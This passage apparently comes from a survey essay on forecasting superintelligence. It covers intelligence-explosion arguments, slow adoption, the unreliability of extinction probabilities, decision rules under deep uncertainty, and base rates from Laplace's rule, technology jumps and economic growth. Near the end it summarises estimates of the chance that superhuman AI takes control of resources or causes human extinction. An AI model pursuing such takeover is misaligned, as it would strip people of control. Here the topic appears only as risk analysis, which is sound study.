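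However, whether a gain counts as linear depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, an extra 400 points means roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR, which tests AI systems, has since published one. It measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled human. Like a chess rating, it doesn't measure intelligence directly, but it weakens the claim that performance always grows linearly.

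### How thin is the evidence for an explosion?

Thorstad then examines others' arguments for an explosion. He finds that the philosopher David Chalmers supports the key assumption about returns to intelligence with little more than an example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Bostrom gives more detail in his 2014 book. He suggests, for instance, that an AI system could improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but sees no reason why it would produce superintelligence, since humanity already has the Library of Congress.

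Bostrom also offers a model in which the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. He imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Recalcitrance would then halve each time capacity doubled. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

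He is right about the effort, but his conclusion does not follow for hardware. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit, and later doublings add far more units than early ones. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, so the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom made the trend look somewhat better than it was, but he had its direction right.

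Thorstad has to reply that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware, so his argument depends heavily on that premise. The premise is a good reason to doubt any date for superintelligence extrapolated from a chart of computing power. It does less to rule out faster research, because a company could also speed up its research by running more AI workers of the same ability, which Ord calls a labour explosion.

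### Adoption at the speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a better language model, from the applications that developers build with them and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A better model may appear within months, but developers then have to make it reliable enough for a particular job, and employers have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

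Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant here. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam results. A system that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do most of a lawyer's job.

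This is probably the best use of history in the debate, because it explains why adoption was slow as well as showing that it was. It applies most clearly to jobs and productivity, and less well to AI research, where the developer and the customer are the same company. An AI laboratory can start using its own model as soon as it is ready, without persuading a hospital or a court to change its procedures. Slow adoption could still hold back the model's abilities if the model has to learn from use in the outside world, as self-driving cars did over many years of test driving. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI research, since much of the work takes place on computers.

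Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until systems could match the best people at almost everything. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. So they mainly disagree about how near such systems are, which cannot be settled by looking at how quickly factories adopted electricity.

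### Arguments that no evidence can touch

Each side accuses the other of protecting its view from evidence. Yudkowsky complains that people use the outside view to end discussions too early. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* he accepts that a student's past assignments are enough to predict when the next one will be finished, because there are many of them and the next is very similar. Self-improving AI has no such close precedent. A LessWrong user had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true, while Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would class it with the origin of life. Each class gives a different forecast, and he called the resulting argument "reference class tennis".

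Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was questioning the quality of the concepts behind them. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions, but still objected to the 2008 post, which had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating AI as an exception. Hanson was entitled to warn that such arguments are often weak, but this does not show that any particular argument is weak.

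*But AI is Different*, an anonymous Substack essay, makes the opposite accusation. It is about risk estimates, but the reasoning applies equally to capability forecasts. A sceptic who cites a precedent may hear that superintelligence is unlike anything in the past, and one who mentions a bottleneck may hear that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. Because nobody has specified the system, its defenders can make it differ from any precedent in whatever way they need, so no observation of present systems could count against their view.

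This is a fair criticism of anyone who answers every obstacle by assuming more intelligence. It does not apply to Chan and colleagues, who state what would prove them wrong, such as an r below 1. The essay also argues that we should not trust theoretical predictions about AI when people still disagree about the causes of past events, such as how much the internet added to economic output. The historical approach has the same problem, because someone who cites electricity as a precedent needs to know why it spread slowly and whether the same causes apply to AI. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out of one.

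### Which premises could be tested

Several of the historical premises could be tested. Hanson's view implies that ideas leak and that rivals stay close to the leader. If one AI company automated its research and its lead then grew from months to years, that would count strongly against his view. To test Thorstad's premise about bottlenecks, a company could record how long whole research projects take as it automates more of their steps. If the steps still done by people take up a growing share of the time and projects barely get faster, he is right about where the limit lies. Testing his claim that ideas get harder to find would require measuring λ and β within AI research, since the figures for drugs and crops could be very different.

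Narayanan and Kapoor's account is testable too. Researchers could measure the time between a system's first success on a realistic version of a job and its routine use in that job, and compare this delay with those for earlier technologies. They could also check whether systems keep improving at a job before anyone has deployed them in it. If they do, slow adoption limits capability less than the account suggests.

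Other premises are harder to test. No experiment can establish how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires, or whether self-improving AI is more like electricity or the origin of life. Thorstad's claim about intelligence and computing power is only partly empirical, because people would first have to agree on a scale for intelligence.

Timing makes all of these tests harder to interpret. Both Yudkowsky and Chan et al. expect the loop to become powerful only once AI systems do most of the research, so they would also predict roughly a long period of ordinary progress before then. Such a period would be evidence against forecasts of an early explosion, but not against the loop itself.

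## The case that no trustworthy probability is available

Some people accept that superintelligence is plausible but think anyone who attaches a probability to it is guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a detailed argument of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their reasoning also applies to forecasts of capability.

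The argument begins with the claim that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast has to explain to them where the forecast came from, whereas nobody has to justify the odds they give on a horse race.

### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past frequencies, a trustworthy model, and the forecaster's own judgement.

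Past frequencies work well for car insurance, where an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers and choosing a different set of drivers might change its estimate by 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI's own record is not much more useful. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's technology.

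A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has directly observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often one should happen by extrapolating from the relationship between energy and frequency in thousands of small impacts. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some forecasters of AGI have similarly assumed that it would need about as much computation as a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than the physics of asteroids. The growth equation also lacks that kind of support.

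The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons contained speculation rather than quantitative models.

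Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who had answered a similar question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, while the audience's was between 40% and 60%. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but so may the audience's choice to attend an event about this risk.

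Agreement between estimates may mean little if they have a common source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 language models. The paper warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the answers may add no information beyond those polls.

Other estimates cannot be meaningfully averaged because they differ in their time frames and conditions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites one researcher who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Another reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

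### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past successes may not justify trust in a new forecast. Someone who is good at predicting elections, they say, has no special authority on whether aliens will land. They add that a track record can hardly show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a standard scoring rule scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

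This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and a similar calculation gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts. The argument still holds, because that is far more than anyone could make carefully.

This is less relevant to superintelligence, however, because many forecasters give it a probability of 20% or 50%. A few hundred settled questions are enough to check whether someone's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time. It is harder to tell whether skill on those questions carries over to forecasting superintelligence.

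Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. Milestones occur regularly, so correct forecasts of earlier ones are evidence of skill. But a milestone defined precisely enough to check may not matter much. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition was too weak to matter for policy.

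A forecaster could therefore give a trustworthy probability for next year's benchmark results but not for superintelligence, which has no agreed test and no earlier instances.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In the 1920s the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk each time it spins a roulette wheel, while someone opening a new kind of business faces uncertainty. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) quotes Knight's view that a measurable uncertainty is so different from an unmeasurable one that it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all".

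People facing Knight's kind of uncertainty can still list what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing the risks of advanced AI, argues that for AI even that list may be incomplete. It calls this "radical uncertainty", a term borrowed from John Kay and Mervyn King.

Planners call uncertainty deep when people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. Forecasters of superintelligence disagree about all three. Some model AI as a research process that accelerates itself, and others as a technology that spreads only as fast as institutions adopt it. In the growth equation, plausible values of r lie on both sides of the threshold. Automated research might lead to superintelligence, to Ord's labour explosion or to something nobody has described.

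*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on the economics of climate change, calls sensitivity analysis the most common way to deal with deep uncertainty. Analysts try different models or values and check whether the conclusion stays roughly the same. Dates from the growth equation do badly on this check because a small change in λ−β near the threshold moves them by years.

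### Why informed people still disagree

In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues looked at how this uncertainty affects AGI forecasts. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms, trend extrapolations and models based on computing power. The review was not systematic, and much of the literature it covers is blog posts and forum discussions.

Language models drafted most of the review from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors corrected invented citations, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than the sources justified, and each of them checked every reference. Language models learn from the same published forecasts that the review assesses, so the review is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as independent confirmation of any of them.

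Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and predictions of specific dates as weak ones. They cite a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely even about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a fairly precise event. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

Some researchers trace much of the disagreement about AGI to different views on whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach it, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI research will speed up as AI systems do more of it. More data may not settle these disputes, because researchers don't agree on what counts as evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* similarly attributes disagreement about whether AGI will transform society to people's beliefs about history and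 technological change rather than to technical facts.

This disagreement is good evidence that no method has earned general trust, but weaker evidence that nobody has a well-founded probability, because some of the people who disagree may be wrong.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a published date for AGI could affect the event it predicts by changing when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became an industry plan. Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they missed the expected pace, and Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

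A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could attract money and researchers and so speed up progress, or it could alarm governments into slowing progress down. In the second case, the forecast might turn out wrong even if it was reasonable when it was made. Some of the companies that invest most in AI also predict the earliest dates, so their spending can appear to confirm those dates but is not independent evidence for them.

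Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, such as when a capability would arrive under different levels of investment. An estimate of 20% on its own is of little help to an official who wants to know whether a policy would change it. They also advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for, and then ask how well existing plans would work in them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for this purpose, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

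### Does every decision imply odds?

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about an event that has never happened. They object that refusing to state a probability only hides it. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $10 billion if superintelligence arrived by 2035 and would otherwise be wasted. If it cares only about the average financial result, spending makes sense if the chance is above 10% but not if it is below. Officials who call the chance unknowable still have to decide whether to spend the money.

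*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned of disaster also had no large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is itself one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested estimates.

Leaving out a numerical probability can also mislead. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) is wary of saying only that the probability of an AI catastrophe is "nonzero", because people tend to hear "very small". He estimates it at around 10% over the next hundred years.

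Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay reasonably asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked, again reasonably, whether policies should also help if the risk were high.

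Narayanan and Kapoor's better defence is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify it. This is a reasonable principle for governments, but it is about who has to supply the evidence, and we can't use it to estimate how likely superintelligence is. It also doesn't help a company or a person making their own plans, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may be useful for private decisions.

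The Bayesian objection is limited, though, because a government that spends the $1 billion acts as if the chance is above 10%, and that choice is equally consistent with 11% and 90%. Someone who cannot justify a single figure could therefore use imprecise probabilities, which allow a range. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes the general version, in which a person facing Knight's kind of uncertainty holds a set of probability distributions instead of one.

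If officials think the chance is between 20% and 60%, they should spend the money, since the whole range is above 10%. A range of 5% to 60% does not settle the matter. Officials also have to defend the ends of their range, which may be as hard as defending a single number. But many decisions do not need much precision. Discussing a survey in which researchers' estimates varied widely, a reader of the commentator Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies.

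### When a choice needs no probability

Officials can also look for a policy that works acceptably in every scenario they consider. The table compares doing nothing with two policies: a small public team that tests AI systems and a strict limit on training larger models. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Illustrative net benefit | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
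|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | +1 | +3 | +10 |
| Strict limits | −20 | −5 | +40 |

The testing team is better than doing nothing however fast progress is, so a government can fund it without deciding how likely each speed is. Strict limits are better than doing nothing only if progress is fast, so the government needs at least a rough probability of fast progress to justify them by their average benefit.

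Now suppose it can adopt only one of the two. Strict limits have the higher average benefit if the chance of fast progress is above about 41%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between slow and steady progress. The testing team does better if the chance is below about 21%. Between those figures, the better choice depends on the relative chances of slow and steady progress. Two officials who put the chance of fast progress at 50% and 80% could therefore still agree on strict limits, but two who put it at 10% and 60% would favor different policies.

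*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes two rules that use no probabilities. The max-min rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Here that policy is the testing team, which gains at least 1, while strict limits could lose 20. According to the paper, this rule is often too conservative.

A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best policy in hindsight, and the min-max regret rule is to pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The testing team falls 30 short of strict limits if progress is fast, and strict limits fall 21 short of the testing team if progress is slow. Since 21 is less than 30, the rule favors strict limits.

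The two rules give opposite answers from the same table, so officials who avoid probabilities still have to justify their choice of rule. They must also choose which scenarios to include. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. A planner who leaves an invasion out of the table has in effect judged it too unlikely to matter.

This approach works best for fairly cheap measures that are useful however fast AI develops. Sarma and colleagues suggest building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They class strict near-term safety requirements as a bet on early AGI, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs as a bet on late AGI. Members of Congress and outside experts discussed similar "no-regrets" actions at a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

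*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies the idea to national security. It argues that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its later options open, rather than on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

Even these measures use money and staff that could go elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues note that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. A government choosing among such measures would still need some idea of which scenarios deserve the most attention.

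### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Officials can postpone some expensive choices by agreeing now on what evidence would make them reconsider. One example is Sarma and colleagues' milestone of AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help. Another is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

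A trigger lets people who disagree about a distant event base decisions on something they can observe sooner. An official who expects superintelligence in 2030 and one who expects it in 2060 could agree today to review their plans if AI systems complete those software projects, though they would still have to specify what counts as completion. The trigger based on research is harder to define, because "half of AI research" could mean half the working hours, half the tasks or half the computer code. Outsiders would also need data that only AI companies have.

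Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that automatically activate a particular policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-perfect scores on tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people often dispute what they mean once a system crosses them. A commitment to review plans is easier to make but also easier to ignore.

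The right trigger depends on the decision. For security, Sarma and colleagues would respond when a system demonstrates a dangerous capability, because the system could do harm before many people use it. For jobs, they would wait for measurable effects on employment, wages and productivity. But governments may need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so they would have to start before those effects appear.

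Triggers are useful only if they leave enough time to act. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, and progress speeds up as quickly as Chan and colleagues' central values imply, starting when AI systems do half of the research could be too late. To choose a trigger, officials therefore need some view of how fast AI might progress.

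## Comparable cases and the base rates they give

One way to estimate how fast AI might progress is to look at similar cases, though superintelligence has no exact precedent. Scientists have pursued other difficult goals for decades, some technologies have leapt far ahead of their own trends, the world economy has sped up, and one species has already become far more capable than the rest. Researchers have derived a base rate from each of these histories, but people disagree about whether any of them resembles superintelligence closely enough to be worth using.

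### Seventy years of failure

The simplest estimate uses only the length of time people have been trying. AI researchers usually date their field to 1956, when a group met at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of their central aims ever since. Suppose each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to conclude in such a case, using the example of someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that before the first trial, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a success, the probability of success on the next one is then:

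1 / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, a success and a failure, and taking the proportion of successes. After 70 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. For the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failure in each:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

That leaves about a 12% chance of success within ten years.

The rule looks much worse when we apply it to 1956. With no trials on record, it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that this early optimism inflates all the later estimates. He compares it to predicting how long a month-old building will last from its age alone. The rule would suggest about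 one more month, although most buildings last far longer.

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the starting probability of 1/2 with a lower one taken from comparable cases. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, where a prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the simplest version of his model gives a chance of 1/(N + n) in the next year after n failures, and m/(N + n + m − 1) within the next m years. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table applies these formulas to 70 failed years.

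| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Davidson favours starting values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. Someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

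When the starting value is low, the failures change it little. Seventy failures reduce Laplace's figure from 1/2 to 1/72, but reduce 1/300 only to 1/370. This weakens a common argument that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed to build it for so long. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% needs another reason, such as having expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

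### Where the starting value comes from

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the starting value. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, and he considers the most informative to be ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a starting value of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within fifty years, or a starting value of 1/50.

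Two other classes give upper limits. If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as people expect AGI to, Davidson puts AGI's starting value below 1/130. Researchers were pursuing about ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected an average of fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade, which suggests a limit of about 1/100. The last class is notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

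The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thinks they resemble AGI the least. The class he thinks resembles it most depends on a list he compiled himself. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could reach estimates that differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the method, rejected it, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI or to give that trial a probability. Davidson defends the trials as just a convenient way to spread probability over possible waiting times. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after fifty years the two models agreed to within about a factor of two. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because it arises from neither model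 containing any information about how many steps remain.

### Counting research instead of years

AI researchers do far more work in a year now than they did in 1960, so it seems odd to count both years as one trial each. Suppose instead that a trial is a doubling of all the AI research that people have ever done. As an illustration, say there have been 20 doublings since 1956 and there will be another 5 in the next ten years. Laplace's rule then gives:

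21/22 × 22/23 × … × 25/26 = 21/26 ≈ 0.81

Counting the field's history in doublings instead of years raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 12% to 19%, even though the rule and the history are the same. By the end of the next ten years, that decade would account for an eighth of the field's years but a fifth of its doublings.

Changing only the size of the unit affects the result much less than changing our view of what brings AGI closer. If each month is a trial, there have been 840 failures, and the chance for the next ten years is 12.5%, almost the same as with years. Counting doublings of work assumes that going from a thousand to two thousand years of work helps as much as going from a million to two million. That assumption makes sense if nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires.

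Davidson made the same change with real data and his own lower starting values. He measured the growth of AI research by published papers, which increased about 11% a year, well above the 4.3% average for American research as a whole. The change raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in the computing power of the largest training run raised it to 15%. Part of that rise came from a later starting point. Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000, so earlier failures may be weak evidence.

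His overall estimate combines these versions and gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. He set the weights by intuition. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. No program met that definition by the end of 2025, so his central assumptions now give 4.6%.

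Even the fullest version leaves out what AI systems can do. The version that counts years would produce the same result today even if the best program could barely play draughts. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, so that others could add it to his starting point. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were so much less capable than AGI. As systems improve, it could make them too low.

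### How often technologies jump

A waiting time doesn't show whether AGI would arrive gradually or all at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for technologies that had suddenly jumped far ahead of their past trend. It measured each jump in years of progress. Suppose a machine's output stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the new design is 95 years early.

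The researchers counted a jump as substantial if it equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equaled more than a hundred. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to measure it against. Of 38 trends, 20 had a substantial jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps in the collection, equal to about seven thousand years of earlier progress in the energy released per unit of weight.

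AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so we can't conclude that a third of technologies jump. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade. That figure is biased downward, because some trends include long ancient periods with very poor records.

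Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as ship size, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. For example, nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in destructive power per dollar. A sudden gain on one AI test is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in overall ability. The AI trends in the collection were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs' ratings had no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the 2012 system that helped start the present boom in AI, did not produce a jump that large in image recognition either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

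Whether a case counts as a jump can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it had been following a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

An intelligence explosion would be a lasting increase in the speed of progress, and it need not begin with a jump of this kind. AI Impacts noted several such increases. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.4 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Growth in the air speed record went from 16 miles per hour a year to 129. These increases,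 of between two and fourteen times, make the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues consider look less unusual. But the examples are hand-picked and come from narrow measures, and none of them involved automating invention itself.

### The growth of the world economy

Long-run economic growth is a broader measure, and historians' estimates of it go back thousands of years. In one interpretation of this history, Hanson's, growth was steady between four abrupt jumps in its rate. At 3.5% a year, the world economy doubles in about twenty years. Hanson thought that after another jump it could double every month, about 240 times as fast. But with only four earlier jumps, two of them before farming, we can infer very little about when another would come.

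Others fit one smooth curve that keeps getting steeper. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted such a curve, with random shocks, to about twelve thousand years of economic output. Its median path reached infinity in 2047. On this reading, the slower growth of recent decades would be a temporary departure from the trend, whereas Hanson's implies steady growth until the next jump.

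The 1960 population forecast is a good test of the smooth curve, since more than sixty years of later data exist. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, used 24 estimates of world population. The equation they fitted, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives it, was:

dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

N is the population, a is a constant, and the best value of k was about 1. The equation has the same form as the one for self-improving AI, with k in place of λ−β. When k is 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until 13 November 2026 halves. The curve put the population at about 2.7 billion in 1960, 67 years before that date, so it implied 5.4 billion in 1993, nearly 11 billion in 2010 and over 21 billion in 2018. The real population was about 7 billion in 2010.

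For three decades, though, the forecast did well. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found the population still ahead of the curve at the halfway point in 1994. Growth began to fall behind around then. In 1990 the curve had thirty years of successful prediction behind it, a better record than any forecast of AGI has today, but trusting it for the next thirty would have been a mistake.

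The population curve failed because people began having fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. While the curve held, a larger population grew at a higher percentage rate, and falling birth rates ended that. The equivalent for AI would be better software no longer producing proportionally more research, perhaps because the researchers ran short of chips. Nobody could have predicted the change from the population curve alone. They would have had to study why people have children, so the episode is a better argument against extrapolating a curve than against reasoning from causes.

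Von Foerster and colleagues did state in their subtitle that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The same data could also have supported a date more than seventy years later. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve with k at 1.17 and an infinity near 2100 also fits reasonably well.

Even the right equation might not give a precise date. In the version of the self-improvement model that Li and colleagues studied, where discoveries arrive at random times, the uncertainty about the remaining time is a constant proportion of that time, even if the forecaster knows every parameter exactly. If a forecast made ten years ahead is uncertain by four years, one made a year ahead is uncertain by about five months.

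### Species, companies and inventions

The remaining comparisons concern what a far more capable newcomer does once it exists. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) assembles dozens of base rates for two outcomes of superhuman AI, human extinction and AI control of resources that people would otherwise have. These are estimates of risk rather than of when superintelligence will arrive, but they show what happens when someone applies the outside view to many analogies at once.

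The estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the choice of analogy explains much of the gap. One analogy compares superhuman AI to the arrival of a more capable species, as when large animals died out soon after humans reached their habitats, or when invasive mammals wiped out island birds. The weighted average for this class is a 6.7% chance of extinction. Another analogy treats superhuman AI as one more proposed threat to humanity, like asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, and gives an average of about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower.

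Companies and governments are another analogy for superhuman AI, because a large organisation can do things that none of its members can. Freitas-Groff used the share of resources that these organisations control, which averaged 20%. Combining this with other comparable cases gave a range of 5% to 60% for the share that superhuman AI might control. However, people run these organisations, and most of the resources still serve somebody's purposes. Even if the 20% figure is accurate for organisations, it may be a very poor guide to a system that nobody directs.

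No invention has ever caused human extinction, so any estimate of that risk depends almost entirely on the assumptions someone makes before counting. The record of inventions can't show which assumptions are right. Suppose 81 inventions once looked threatening and none caused extinction. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/83, or 1.2%, that the next one will. Freitas-Groff used a common alternative that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the count, which gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

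The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. For the species class, Freitas-Groff gives an ordinary weighted average of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%, calculated by multiplying the estimates together and taking a root. Even someone who accepts the species analogy must therefore choose between two figures that differ by a factor of about thirteen.

### The reference class problem

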